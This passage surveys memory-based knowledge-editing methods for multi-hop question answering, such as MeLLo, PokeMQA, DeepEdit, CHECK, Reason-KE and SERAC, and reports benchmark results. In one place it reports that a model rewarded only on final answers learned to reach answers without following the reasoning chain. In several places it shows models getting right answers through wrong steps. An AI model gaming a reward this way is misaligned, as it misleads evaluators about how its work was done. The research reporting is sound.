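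The last of these claims is the most solid. If an operator deletes the WALL-E sentence, the system answers from the unedited weights again, whereas a weight editor would have to undo a numerical change that may have affected other facts. The claim about leaving the model intact is true of the weights, but the program shows the model the nearest edit at every hop of every question, so unrelated answers stay the same only if the self-check rejects unrelated edits. MQuAKE tests this at unedited hops like Watt's employer. It has no questions wholly outside the scope of the edits, and such questions would make up most of a deployed system's traffic.

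The paper also states some limits. The method needs a fairly capable model, because the model itself splits the question and does the self-check. The researchers tested no model smaller than GPT-J, which has six billion weights. A new kind of task needs new hand-written demonstrations. The retriever has to find every edit that a question depends on, which becomes harder as edits accumulate.

### The 2023 results

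The main experiment varied how many chains had their edits in memory at once. With one edited instance, the memory holds only the edits for the question at hand, at most four sentences. With 3,000, it holds the edits for the entire test set, about 6,100 if one counts repeats. The questions are the same throughout. These are the corrected multi-hop accuracies on MQuAKE-CF, in per cent:

| Model | 1 instance | 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
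|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 38.9 | 20.3 | 15.6 | 14.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.1 | 35.3 | 31.8 | 30.9 |

The first version of the paper, which used the uncorrected subset, gave GPT-3.5 higher scores.

With only a single instance's edits in memory, MeLLo on GPT-J came within two points of the 40.5% that the unedited model scored on the original questions. The two weight editors in this comparison, MEMIT and MEND, reached only 11.8% and 11.7% on the same model, even with written-out reasoning. With all 3,000 instances in memory, MeLLo scored 14.2%, still higher than either weight editor with a single instance. Some of this lead comes from MeLLo's loop, which gives the model each hop as a separate question, rather than from where the edits are stored.

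In the easiest setting, GPT-3.5 had at most four sentences to search and needed to answer only one of three phrasings of each question correctly, but it still failed on nearly half of the questions. Because the memory was so small, those failures must come from steps other than the search: splitting the question, supplying the unedited facts, or judging the retrieved edit.

Most of the further loss occurred as the number of instances grew from 1 to 100. GPT-J lost 18.6 points over that range and only 6.1 more from 100 to 3,000. For GPT-3.5, the losses were 16.8 and 4.4 points. A user with about a hundred corrections would therefore already see most of this loss.

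### Why real changes scored so much higher

On the real changes in MQuAKE-T, GPT-3.5 scored 91.1% with one instance in memory and 85.5% with all 1,868. These scores are higher than those on the counterfactual set, by about 39 points with one instance in memory and 55 points with each full set in memory.

Much of the gap must come from the length of the questions. About three quarters of the MQuAKE-T questions have two hops and only two questions have four hops, while nearly a quarter of the questions in the corrected counterfactual subset have four. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA*, ran MeLLo on the counterfactual questions with DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, and reported the results by length. Without irrelevant edits in the memory, it answered 80.9% of two-hop questions, 40.3% of three-hop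 questions and 9.3% of four-hop questions. Applying these rates to the mix of lengths in each dataset gives about 48% for the counterfactual set and 71% for MQuAKE-T. This is a rough estimate from a different model, but it suggests that length alone could account for more than half of the initial gap.

Counterfactual chains also contain more edits, with an average of two compared with exactly one in an MQuAKE-T chain, so the retriever and the self-check have more chances to miss a relevant edit.

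The remaining explanations are conjecture. Real edits are plausible, so a model may accept that a country has a new head of government more readily than that an eighteenth-century engineer created a 2008 film. The real edits also cover only six relations, and many chains probably share the same change of office-holder. If so, the full memory holds far fewer than 1,868 distinct sentences, which would help explain why GPT-3.5 lost only 5.6 points as the memory filled up.

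### Later runs on newer models

When Zhong and colleagues ran their tests, GPT-3.5 was among the strongest models available, but stronger ones have long since appeared. They argued that MeLLo works especially well on strong models, which follow the prompt more reliably, so scores should be better today. Later researchers mostly use MeLLo as a baseline for their own methods. *HyperPatch* (Chan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) used the corrected subset of 3,000 chains. Liu and colleagues used an existing smaller set of 2,002, which leaves out every chain whose expected answer another chain's edits would change.

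| Test | Model | 1 instance | 100 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 52.1 | 35.3 | 30.9 |
| Chan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 51.9 | 46.4 | 43.3 |
| Chan and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 43.8 | 37.4 | 35.3 |
| Liu and colleagues | LLaMA-3-8B | 36.6 | 21.3 | 14.3 |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 46.4 | 41.8 | 34.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 33.2 | 22.9 | 17.2 |

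With one instance in memory, none of the newer models beats GPT-3.5. But Qwen3-8B's score drops much less as the memory fills, by less than 9 points compared with 21 for GPT-3.5. All of these are small models by 2026 standards, so the table doesn't show how MeLLo would perform with the strongest ones.

GPT-4o-mini scored 35.3% in one paper and 17.2% in the other. The test sets differ, but the one with the lower score should be easier because it has shorter questions and no conflicting edits, so the difference probably comes from the implementation. MeLLo needs the model to reproduce a layout of labelled lines exactly. The version of GPT-3.5 that Zhong and colleagues used simply continued a text, but current chat models answer messages and may add remarks or run steps together, so each team has to adapt the prompt and the program that reads the output. Wu and colleagues chose DeepSeek-V3 for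 MeLLo because their first attempts with a Qwen model had gone badly, while Chan and colleagues got their better results with Qwen3-8B. A MeLLo score therefore applies to one combination of model, prompt and program.

MeLLo has kept its advantage over weight editing. Chan and colleagues also edited Qwen3-8B with MEMIT and supplied the correct subquestions, which MeLLo has to generate. MEMIT scored 29.2% with the edits from one instance and 1.6% with the edits from all of them, while MeLLo scored 51.9% and 43.3%. Their own system, HyperPatch, scored 76.2% with all edits. It also keeps its facts outside the model, but it starts from a store of existing facts and updates that, so it depends less on the model to fill in the unedited hops.

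#### Right answers by the wrong route

Both papers also report hop-wise accuracy, which counts a question only if every intermediate step is also right. MeLLo scores much lower on this measure. With one instance in memory, GPT-4o-mini gave the right final answer to 43.8% of Chan and colleagues' questions but got every step right for only 18.7%. In Liu and colleagues' test, the figures were 33.2% and 8.2%. Liu and colleagues require the path to match the expected one exactly, so a model that sensibly merges two hops would fail. Still, for more than half of the answers that the main measure counts as correct, the model didn't follow the expected chain of facts.

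Hop-wise accuracy also barely changes as the memory grows. For Qwen3-8B it was 35.5% with one instance, 37.2% with 100 and 36.0% with all of them, while accuracy on final answers fell from 51.9% to 43.3%. The net loss was therefore in answers that the model had reached without getting every hop right.

The WALL-E example suggests why. When the memory holds only the two edits for that question, one of them contains the final answer, so a model that mistakenly copies from whatever it retrieves has a fair chance of writing "Beijing". With thousands of other edits in memory, the same mistake produces an unrelated city. The one-instance setting therefore overstates the method's accuracy, and the differences between the table's columns partly reflect the loss of these lucky answers.

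Wu and colleagues found that in 1,852 of 3,000 questions, the final answer is the new object of an edit. MeLLo with DeepSeek-V3 answered 56.8% of these correctly. Together with their other figures, this implies that it answered only about 22% of the remaining questions correctly. In those, the model has to use an edited fact to reach another fact that it learned in training.

The results by number of edits are consistent with this. MeLLo answered 41.5% of questions with one edit and 55.7% of those with two, although the questions with two edits are slightly longer on average. When a question has more edits, fewer of its hops are like Watt's employer, where the model has to know the fact itself and reject an irrelevant sentence. Accuracy fell to 30.6% with three or four edits, but those questions have at least three hops.

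#### Long questions

MeLLo's accuracy falls faster as questions get longer than independent errors at each hop would explain. With DeepSeek-V3, it answered 80.9% of two-hop questions correctly. If every hop had the same chance of success, that would mean about 90% accuracy per hop, and so about 73% on three-hop questions and 65% on four-hop questions. It actually scored 40.3% and 9.3%.

MeLLo's wrong answers don't come mainly from missing knowledge. Liu and colleagues tested it on 429 four-hop questions in which all four facts were edited. For each question, the memory held only those four sentences, which were all the model needed. MeLLo still answered only 10.5% correctly with LLaMA-3-8B, 8.4% with GPT-4o-mini and 31.1% with DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

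Part of the cause may be a limit on the number of model calls, which a program running the loop needs in case the model never writes a final answer. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025), for example, limited MeLLo to five hops to keep the running time reasonable. A four-hop question needs five model calls, so a limit of four would cut off every four-hop question just before its final answer and leave a three-hop question no room for an unnecessary subquestion. That would produce a pattern much like Wu and colleagues', though whether this happened in their test is a guess. The other likely cause is the model's choice of subquestions. Each one has to cover a single fact, in wording close enough to the stored sentence for the retriever to find it, and there are more ways to split a longer question badly.

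## Splitting a question into steps

A badly split question can make MeLLo miss an edit even when the memory is correct and the retriever works. In *DeepEdit*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested MeLLo on the question of which continent the writer of the novel *1984* died in. The edits said that George Orwell died in Bucharest and that Bucharest is in North America, so the expected answer was North America. The model's first subquestion was who wrote the novel, which it answered correctly. Its second was "In which continent did George Orwell die?", with the tentative answer "Europe". The retriever returned the sentence about Orwell dying in Bucharest, and the model classified this as consistent with "Europe", which was reasonable because Bucharest really is in Europe. But the subquestion combined two hops, so the program never searched for Bucharest's continent and didn't find the second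 edit.

In-context decomposition means having a model split a question into single-hop subquestions by following worked examples in its prompt. In ordinary written-out reasoning, a model also states intermediate facts, but they only have to help it reach an answer. In MeLLo, each subquestion is also used to search the stored edits, so it has to cover a single fact, as each edit does.

The technique is older than MeLLo. In 2022, Press and colleagues introduced self-ask prompting, in which a model writes follow-up questions and answers them before answering the original question. They also showed that a search engine could supply those answers. Least-to-most prompting, from the same year, has the model list simpler subproblems and then solve them in order, adding each answer to the prompt for the next.

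Writing all the subquestions in advance doesn't work well for edited facts. To find the prime minister's wife, the model has to generate the subquestion "Who is Rishi Sunak's spouse?", and it can't do that until it has the answer to the first subquestion, which comes from an edit. If it generates both at the start, it will probably put "Boris Johnson" in the second, and the rest of the chain will be based on the old fact. The model can still list the relations in advance (head of government, then spouse) and leave a blank for the person. Some of the designs below do this and fill in the blanks in order.

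### What models can chain without writing steps

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) measured how well open models combine facts with reasoning switched off, so that they had to answer immediately. They drew chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, 200 for each length, using relations that have a single object. A two-hop example is "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" They removed chains with shortcuts, such as a direct link between two entities that should be two hops apart.

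The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained all the facts, mixed with 16 decoy chains that used the same relations, and every entity had an invented name so that the model couldn't answer from memory. In the second, the prompt contained none of the facts, and the test used only chains for which the model could recall each fact separately. In the third, the prompt contained the facts with the entities' real names, again among decoys, so the model could use both the prompt and its memory.

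These results cover three models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron. All three combined two facts in 100% of cases when the facts were in the prompt, but in only 37% to 64% when the facts were in the weights, although they knew each fact. With the facts in the prompt, accuracy was at least 94% at three hops, then fell steeply. Kimi scored 81% at four hops, 58% at five and 29% at six, while DeepSeek fell to chance level by five hops and Nemotron by six. From the weights alone, no model scored above 12% at four hops. Having the facts in both the prompt and the weights helped most on the longest chains. At six hops, the models scored 36% to 71% with real names in the prompt, compared with 4% to 29% with invented names and 2% to 6% from the weights alone.

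Decomposition therefore matters most when the hops depend on knowledge from training. If a short chain is stated entirely in the prompt, a model can follow it without intermediate steps. Most questions about edits have some hops in the prompt and others in the weights. ImplicitHop doesn't test this mixture. The system still needs good search queries to get the right edits into the prompt.

### Giving the model fewer jobs

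Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) argued in *PokeMQA* that the tasks in MeLLo's single prompt interfere with each other. They moved the self-check from the model to two small trained classifiers, which decide whether a stored edit answers the current subquestion. If the classifiers find such an edit, the program adds it to the prompt and the model answers from it. Otherwise the model answers from its weights.

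PokeMQA also helps the model write the first subquestion, when it has only the original question to work from. A program finds the named entity in the question, looks it up in Wikidata and adds a short note about its type, such as "Messi, a human".

Gu and colleagues introduced hop-wise accuracy, the share of questions for which a method gets every step right. Later researchers used it to show how often MeLLo reaches a right answer through wrong steps. With GPT-3.5 and one instance's edits in memory, MeLLo gave the right final answer to 57.4% of questions but got every step right for only 28.8%. PokeMQA gave the right final answer to 67.3% and got every step right for 56.4%. Without the Wikidata note, PokeMQA's hop-wise accuracy was 49.0%, so about 20 of the 28 points it gained over MeLLo came from the new division of labour and the rest from the note. With all the edits in memory, hop-wise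 accuracy was 39.8% for PokeMQA and 25.3% for MeLLo.

### Checking steps and trying alternatives

PokeMQA still follows a single path, so one mistake can make every later step wrong. Guo, Sun and colleagues illustrate this in *Mitigating Error Accumulation in Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering* with a question about the country of the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*. The model answers "Mozart", but the retriever returns an irrelevant sentence about the author of *The Little Prince*, which the model wrongly takes as a contradiction. It then asks which country Saint-Exupéry comes from, and no later step returns to *Figaro*.

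DeepEdit tries to catch such mistakes as they happen. Its steps are statements instead of questions. The model writes the next fact in its reasoning, and the program retrieves several edits close to that statement. The statement and the edits all become candidates for the next step, and the model checks each one against four conditions:

- It doesn't repeat an earlier step.
- It connects to the step before it.
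- It doesn't conflict with an edit.
- It is relevant to the question.

Among the candidates that pass, the program ranks edited facts above the model's own statement, and closer edits above more distant ones. If a path doesn't lead to an answer, the program can go back and try another candidate. It stops at the first answer it finds. On the Orwell question, DeepEdit went from Orwell to Bucharest, then to North America.

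Wang and colleagues scored only one phrasing of each question, which is stricter than the usual practice of taking the best result from three. With a GPT-3.5 model and the edits from 100 instances in memory, DeepEdit answered 49.1% correctly and MeLLo 32.2%. On the 429 four-hop questions in which every fact has an edit, the scores were 52.0% and 4.7%. The preference for edits suits these questions particularly well because an edit is the right choice at every hop. Each of the four conditions helped, and removing the requirement that a step connect to the previous one lowered the score the most, from 49.1% to 42.9%.

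The accuracy of the checks depends on the model that makes them. GPT-3.5 got over 90% of them right and LLaMA-2-7B about 80%. With LLaMA-2-7B and all the edits in memory, DeepEdit scored 11.2%, barely above MeLLo's 10.8%.

Guo and colleagues' own method, Tree of Editing, explores several paths at once. At each step, the model writes three different subquestions. A small separate model, trained to detect contradictions between sentences, determines whether to replace each answer with the retrieved edit. The program scores the results for relevance and usefulness, and continues from the best two. Once it has enough complete paths, it takes the answer from the path with the highest average score.

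With Llama-3-8B, Tree of Editing answered 53.1% of questions on MQuAKE-CF and MeLLo answered 30.4%. Tree of Editing scored 42.0% when restricted to one subquestion per step, so about half of its lead came from trying alternatives. Expanding five subquestions and keeping three gave no further gain on this test. Continuing from the worst-scoring results instead of the best lowered accuracy to 23.4%. On a single graphics processor, the method took two to three times as long as methods that follow one path.

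### Planning the whole chain first

A model that can plan the relations in advance can leave the rest to a program. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Multi-Hop Question Answering with Knowledge Graph Integration in Evolving Environments*, built GMeLLo on this idea. For a question about the capital of the country of citizenship of the child of Eeyore's creator, the model writes this plan:

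Eeyore → creator → ?x → child → ?y → country of citizenship → ?z → capital → ?m

A program turns the plan into a query by filling in a template in SPARQL, a query language for knowledge graphs. It runs the query on a version of Wikidata in which the edits have replaced the old links. The graph also supplies the unedited facts, such as James Watt's employer, so these no longer have to come from the model. Separately, the model answers the question directly, with the edits closest to the question in its prompt. GMeLLo uses the graph's answer, or the model's if the query finds nothing.

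On GPT-J, the graph query alone solved 43.3% of MQuAKE-CF cases regardless of the number of edits, because it follows exact links instead of searching for similar sentences. Direct answers were right in 71.0% of cases with one instance's edits available and 12.2% with the edits from all 3,000 instances. Combining the two methods raised these scores to 76.3% and 49.0%.

The gain from 71.0% to 76.3% is misleading. When Chen and colleagues counted individual questions in that setting, the graph corrected 8.1% of them and spoiled 12.5%, so fewer were answered correctly, but the score still rose under the best-of-three rule. When the store held all the edits, the graph clearly helped, correcting 25.0% of questions and spoiling 0.7%.

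GMeLLo also had an advantage that a deployed system wouldn't have, because the model chose only from a list of 50 relations, which the researchers compiled by having GPT-3.5 look for Wikidata relations in the test questions. Even so, Vicuna-7B often picked the wrong relation or put a triple in the wrong order, as in "Richard Dawkins → author → Misery" for an edit that makes Dawkins the author of *Misery*.

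*Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* presents CHECK, a method that tests a plan before using it. The idea comes from compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a computer can run, which reject code that passes text to a function expecting a number. CHECK treats each relation as a function whose input and output are a person, a place or a thing. "Creator", for instance, takes a thing and gives a person. The output of each relation should match the input of the next, and the penalty for a plan is the number of places where they don't match:

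$$A = \sum_{i} m_i, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } T^{\text{out}}_i = T^{\text{in}}_{i+1} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $T^{\text{in}}_i$ and $T^{\text{out}}_i$ are the input and output types of relation $i$.

Suppose a model plans the WALL-E question as creator, headquarters, employer. "Creator" gives a person, but "headquarters" applies to a thing, and the place it gives doesn't fit "employer", which applies to a person. These two mismatches give the plan a penalty of 2. CHECK tries every other order and finds that creator, employer, headquarters has no mismatches. If several orders fit, CHECK takes the one that moves the fewest relations. If none fits, it has the model write a new plan with more random word choice. CHECK then works through the plan hop by hop, using a stored edit when one is similar enough and the model's own answer otherwise.

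Type checks can't always detect steps in the wrong order. For example, the father of Ivanka Trump's spouse is Charles Kushner, but the spouse of her father is Melania Trump. The "father" and "spouse" relations both link a person to a person, so CHECK would accept either plan for either question.

The paper compares CHECK with the earlier designs on the same small models. These are the results for Vicuna-7B, in per cent. "Cases" uses the best-of-three rule, and "questions" counts every phrasing separately.

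| Method | MQuAKE-CF, cases | MQuAKE-CF, questions | Four hops and four edits, cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 9.9 | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| DeepEdit | 13.9 | 8.4 | 0.9 |
| PokeMQA | 31.0 | 18.2 | 30.8 |
| CHECK | 47.6 | 30.9 | 48.7 |

The PokeMQA score is close to the 31.6% that Gu and colleagues report for the same model with all the edits in memory, so the comparison looks fair to PokeMQA, at least. DeepEdit scores 0.9% on four-hop questions, compared with about 50% with GPT-3.5, which shows how much it relies on a capable model. CHECK does better with weak models because they only have to write a short plan and answer simple questions. But the comparison tests the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the type check contributes. CHECK's score falls from 47.6% to 30.9% when every phrasing counts, so a user who asks one of these questions once is more likely than not to get a wrong answer.

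### Training a model to do all the steps in one pass

Wu and colleagues' Reason-KE instead trains the model to complete every step in a single response. The prompt contains a set of edits and the question. The model restates the edits, judges which are relevant, decides which to apply and then reasons to an answer. For training, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, write out these four stages for 9,218 examples, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the results.

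Reason-KE averaged 90.2% on MQuAKE-CF's 3,000 test cases, compared with 38.7% for MeLLo running on the much larger DeepSeek-V3. But Reason-KE's prompt always contained the relevant edits, along with up to four irrelevant ones, and the method doesn't search a memory. The 90.2% therefore measures how well a model reasons when given the right facts. A system with thousands of edits would still need a retriever, which would miss a relevant edit for some questions.

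Wu and colleagues state that Reason-KE's training and test sets share no examples, but Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both describe the 3,000 test cases as a random sample from the full MQuAKE-CF, which has 9,218. If Chen and Wang are right, Reason-KE was trained on its own test questions. That overlap probably doesn't explain most of the result, because a version trained on only 1,000 examples written by the weaker Llama-3-8B still averaged 84.8%.

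The most informative experiment trained a model to give only the final answer, without the written reasoning. When the prompt contained no irrelevant edits, this model scored 92.0%, almost as high as the 93.8% scored with all four stages. With the largest number of irrelevant edits, it scored 38.4%, while the full version scored 87.5%. So in this setting, the written steps greatly helped the model ignore irrelevant edits but did little to help it chain the facts. This agrees with ImplicitHop's finding that models can combine a few facts in the prompt without writing anything down.

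#### Rewarding each step

Fine-tuning on worked examples can teach a model to imitate the format without following the edits. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Reason-KE++*, therefore added reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines two parts:

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{process}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{outcome}}$$

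The process part rewards the right number of subquestions, wording close to the reference subquestions, and correct answers to them. The outcome part rewards the right final answer, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. Any solution in the wrong format scores −1.

This raised the average from 90.2% to 95.5%. The largest gains were on longer questions with many irrelevant edits. On three-hop questions, for example, accuracy rose from 84.8% to 94.3%. Rewarding only the final answer also raised final-answer accuracy, but the share of correct reasoning paths fell to 19% because the model learned to find answers without following the chain of facts.

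That result is a reason to be cautious about CoT2Edit, which Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) present in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They also use fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, but their reward covers only the final answer and the format, including whether the response contains words like "step". Their training data is broader, with edits in ordinary prose as well as triples, and about 10,000 generated examples. On MQuAKE, Llama-3-8B scored 92.0% on the measure they use for multi-hop inference, but their main results don't score the reasoning path.

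CoT2Edit searches for the single edit closest to the whole question. But many questions depend on several edits, and an edit to a later hop may share no names with the question, as with the University of Glasgow in the WALL-E example. Training the model to reason better doesn't solve this retrieval problem, which MeLLo's subquestions were meant to solve.

### Hard cases

Some questions can reasonably be split in more than one way, and the right split depends on how the edits were recorded. For example, "In which continent did Orwell die?" is a good subquestion if the memory stores continents of death, but not if it stores cities. GMeLLo avoids much of this problem by choosing relations for edits and questions from the same list, which works as long as the list covers the facts involved. Tree of Editing can try both splits, and its gain from multiple paths suggests that this helps.

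A comparison question such as "Is the British prime minister older than the French president?" involves two chains, one starting from each country, that meet only at the end. GMeLLo and CHECK can't express this because their plans have one starting entity. MeLLo and PokeMQA let the model write freely, so it could finish one chain and begin the other, but their demonstrations show only single chains. DeepEdit might reject the first step of the second chain because it doesn't connect to the step before it. Every question in MQuAKE follows a single chain, so the MQuAKE scores above don't measure how well these designs handle comparisons.

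Counting and listing are harder still. In a separate experiment, Detkov and colleagues gave all 15 models a random network of 50 to 60 nodes, described in the prompt as a list of links. With reasoning off, models could name a direct neighbour of a given node 99% to 100% of the time, but a node exactly two hops away only 9% to 40% of the time. They counted direct neighbours correctly 43% to 69% of the time and listed them all 71% to 100% of the time. For nodes two hops away, no model exceeded 16% for counting or 12% for listing.

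These scores are far below the 100% for two-hop Wikidata chains, even though the prompt again contained all the information. Each relation in the Wikidata chains leads to exactly one object, but a node in the networks has about three links on average, so the model has to follow several branches and leave out nodes it can reach in fewer hops. The finding that models can chain facts in the prompt without writing steps therefore applies only to simple chains.

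A question about the professions of the prime minister's siblings has the same branching structure. To answer it, a system would have to carry a set of people from one step to the next, but the designs in this section pass on only one entity. GMeLLo comes closest to this because SPARQL can count and list, but its template retrieves only one result. MQuAKE doesn't test this either.

In the last hard case, the model gets the right answer despite a wrong intermediate step. Gu and colleagues give an example in which MeLLo, running on GPT-3.5, had to name the head of state of the country that the band Buckcherry comes from. The model generated a subquestion about the country and correctly answered "United States of America". The retriever then returned a sentence naming Joe Biden as the US head of state. The model found no contradiction, but wrote "Joe Biden" as the answer to the subquestion about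 the country and again as its final answer. The benchmark counted the final answer as correct because it matched the expected one.

This shortcut works especially well on MQuAKE-T, where the edit often contains the final answer. With one instance's edit in memory, MeLLo on LLaMA-2-7B answered 97.7% of those questions correctly, but got the whole path right for only 0.21%. PokeMQA answered fewer questions correctly (75.4%) but got the whole path right far more often (60.4%). Planning the chain in advance doesn't rule out right answers from wrong paths. Chen and colleagues found that GMeLLo sometimes gave the right answer from a wrong plan, because Wikidata lists the United States as its own country and an unnecessary "country" step therefore doesn't change the answer.

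## Finding the right edit and recognising when none applies

A subquestion that covers a single fact makes a good search query. The system then has to pick the stored edit that answers it, or recognise that no edit does. It can fail by missing an edit that applies, or by using one that doesn't.

*MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives one example of MeLLo missing an edit that applies and another of it using an edit that doesn't. (Shaochen Zhong led this work, while Zexuan Zhong led MQuAKE.) The first question was about the country of citizenship of Twitter's chief executive, and the memory contained an edit giving Parag Agrawal that job. For the subquestion "Who is Twitter's CEO?", the retriever instead returned a sentence giving Steve Jobs as the chief executive of CBS Corporation. The model rightly ignored it but kept its own answer, Elon Musk, and the next subquestion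 was about Musk's citizenship. The second question was about the capital of the country where the Indian film *Premam* originated. No edit applied to the first hop, and the model's tentative answer was India. The retriever returned a sentence giving Poland as the origin of Carnatic music, the model accepted it, and the next subquestion was about the capital of Poland.

Missing an edit usually produces the outdated answer and can only affect questions that some edit covers. Using the wrong edit can affect any question and may produce an answer that was never right.

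### SERAC: a classifier for scope

MeLLo's design descends from SERAC, which Mitchell, Lin and colleagues developed after their weight editor MEND and described in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022). SERAC checks whether a question is in scope, meaning that some stored edit should change its answer.

SERAC leaves the original model alone and adds three parts: a cache that holds the edits as text, a scope classifier, and a second, small language model called the counterfactual model, which answers as if a given edit were true. When a question $x$ arrives, the classifier $g$ estimates for each cached edit $z_i$ the probability that $x$ is in its scope. The highest estimate determines which model answers:

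$$\tilde{f}(x) = \begin{cases} h(z_{i^*}, x) & \text{if } g(z_{i^*}, x) \geq 0.5 \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i\, g(z_i, x)$$

Here $f$ is the original model and $h$ is the counterfactual model. If no edit reaches 0.5, the user gets the original model's answer.

The faster version of the classifier turns the edit and the question into vectors and takes $e^{-d^2}$ as the probability that the question is in scope, where $d$ is the distance between the vectors. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.69. A slower version reads the two texts together, which helps when they differ in one detail, such as 105,000 deaths in one and 111,000 in the other. Both versions learn from edit-question pairs labelled 1 if the question is in scope and 0 if it isn't. Unlike Contriever, the classifier therefore trains on examples of where an edit stops applying.

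The researchers tested the classifier on ordinary questions and on fact-checking, where the edit is a piece of evidence and the input is a claim. The examples below are for an edit that makes the USS *Lawrence* a Gearing-class destroyer. The last two columns show the percentage of inputs that the classifier got right.

| Input | Example | Questions | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| In scope, easy | A rewording of the edited question | 98.5 | 90.9 (easy and hard together) |
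| In scope, hard | Was the *Lawrence* a Paulding-class destroyer? | 85.5 | – |
| Out of scope, easy | On which continent is Mount Whillans? | 99.6 | 99.3 |
| Out of scope, hard | What type of vessel was the USS *Sumner*? | 96.7 | 70.6 |

With ten edits in the cache, SERAC gave the right new answer to 91.3% of in-scope questions in the harder set and changed 2.8% of out-of-scope answers, compared with 47.8% and 25.5% for MEND. The counterfactual model answered 98.7% of the hard in-scope questions correctly when it had the right edit, so most of SERAC's errors on them came from the classifier. When the researchers kept the classifier but replaced the counterfactual model with the original model, putting the edit in its prompt, success fell to 27.8%.

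SERAC's 99.6% accuracy on unrelated questions may not be enough in a deployed system, where nearly all questions are unrelated to any edit. If one question in a thousand concerned an edit, then out of a million questions SERAC would use an edit correctly for at most 1,000 and wrongly for about 4,000. Adding edits could make this worse, because a single false match among thousands of candidates is enough to replace the original answer.

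SERAC also retrieves only one edit per question, so it can't answer a multi-hop question that depends on two. And it needs a dataset of edits with labelled questions to train its two extra models. MeLLo removes both limits by having the language model itself split the question and check whether each retrieved edit applies.

### How often MeLLo finds the edits it needs

MeLLo has no equivalent of SERAC's 0.5 threshold, so only the self-check can reject an irrelevant edit.

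Zhong and colleagues measured how often the retriever found every edit needed to answer a question. It did so for 88.1% of instances when the memory held only one instance's edits, and for 59.7% when it held the edits from all 3,000 instances.

The MeLLo paper also reports that the model answered 73.1% of questions correctly once the retriever had found everything, which doesn't fit the corrected results. If the retriever succeeds for 59.7% of instances and the model answers 73.1% of those correctly, the total should be at least about 44% (0.597 × 0.731), but the reported total for GPT-3.5 is 30.9%. In the one-instance setting, the total should be at least about 64% (0.881 × 0.731), but the reported total is 52.1%. Version 1 of the paper, which used the uncorrected test cases, reported 41.2% and 68.7%. These are much closer to what 73.1% would imply, so that figure may predate the correction.

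Even if every right answer came from an instance with complete retrieval, the corrected figures mean that the model answered at most 52% of those instances correctly (30.9 / 59.7) with the full memory, and 59% with one instance's edits. Other steps therefore caused many failures, but retrieval probably explains most of the decline as the memory grew. If right answers had fallen in proportion to successful retrieval, accuracy would have dropped from 52.1% to about 35%, a fall roughly four fifths as large as the actual one.

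With only one instance's edits in memory, the retriever had at most four sentences to choose from and still missed a needed edit in 12% of instances. Such a small memory rules out competition from thousands of similar sentences, so the model probably never wrote a subquestion that matched the edit in those cases, as in the Orwell example.

Liu and colleagues use the term "edit skipping" for cases where the system misses a relevant edit. For example, to answer where the First Lady of the United States was born, the model may first generate the subquestion "Who is the First Lady of the United States?" This only loosely resembles a stored sentence naming the president, so retrieval may miss that edit.

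Their system, IRAKE, searches the memory before splitting the question. It retrieves the edits closest to the whole question, and the model picks the one most likely to help. The program then shows the model the question that this edit answers ("Who is the president of the USA?") as a hint for how to split. It withholds the new answer at this stage because an answer that contradicts what the model learned in training may disrupt its reasoning. A second, stricter search uses the resulting subquestion. If the hint leads to no edit, the program can go back and have the model split the question without it.

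With LLaMA-3-8B and all edits in memory, IRAKE answered 55.2% of questions correctly and got every step right for 44.8%. On the same measures, PokeMQA scored 36.8% and 25.0%, and MeLLo scored 14.3% and 7.3%. Some of IRAKE's lead may come from another feature, which adds the worked solution of a similar question to the prompt.

### Deciding that nothing applies

Most recent systems search for an edit and decide whether to use it in separate steps, as SERAC and PokeMQA do. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) trains a selector to label each retrieved edit as relevant or irrelevant to the question. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) similarly trains a component to separate in-scope from out-of-scope questions about images.

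A simpler rule, one of several in *When to Write and When to Suppress* (2026), uses an edit whenever the question contains the name of the edit's subject. This rule would also apply the edit about WALL-E's creator to a question about the film's release date. It would miss the University of Glasgow edit if it checked only the original question.

Another approach is to apply an edit only when the best match scores highly. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, tried this with INLAY, an editor that looks up edits in an external table and leaves the model's weights unchanged. INLAY's checks lowered its accuracy on MQuAKE-CF by up to 15.9 points. Adjusting one threshold reduced the rate of wrongly applied edits only from 18.3% to 18.2%. Raising another threshold from 0.85 to 0.97 changed no decisions, because the wrong matches already scored above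 0.97.

The top candidate's margin over the next-best ones was more informative than its score, because a score of 0.99 means little if four unrelated edits score 0.98. Singh trained a small predictor on two other datasets, using mostly these margins as input. On MQuAKE-CF it separated reliable from unreliable retrievals with an AUROC of 0.956 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), and it raised accuracy by 15.9 points in two of the three test conditions.

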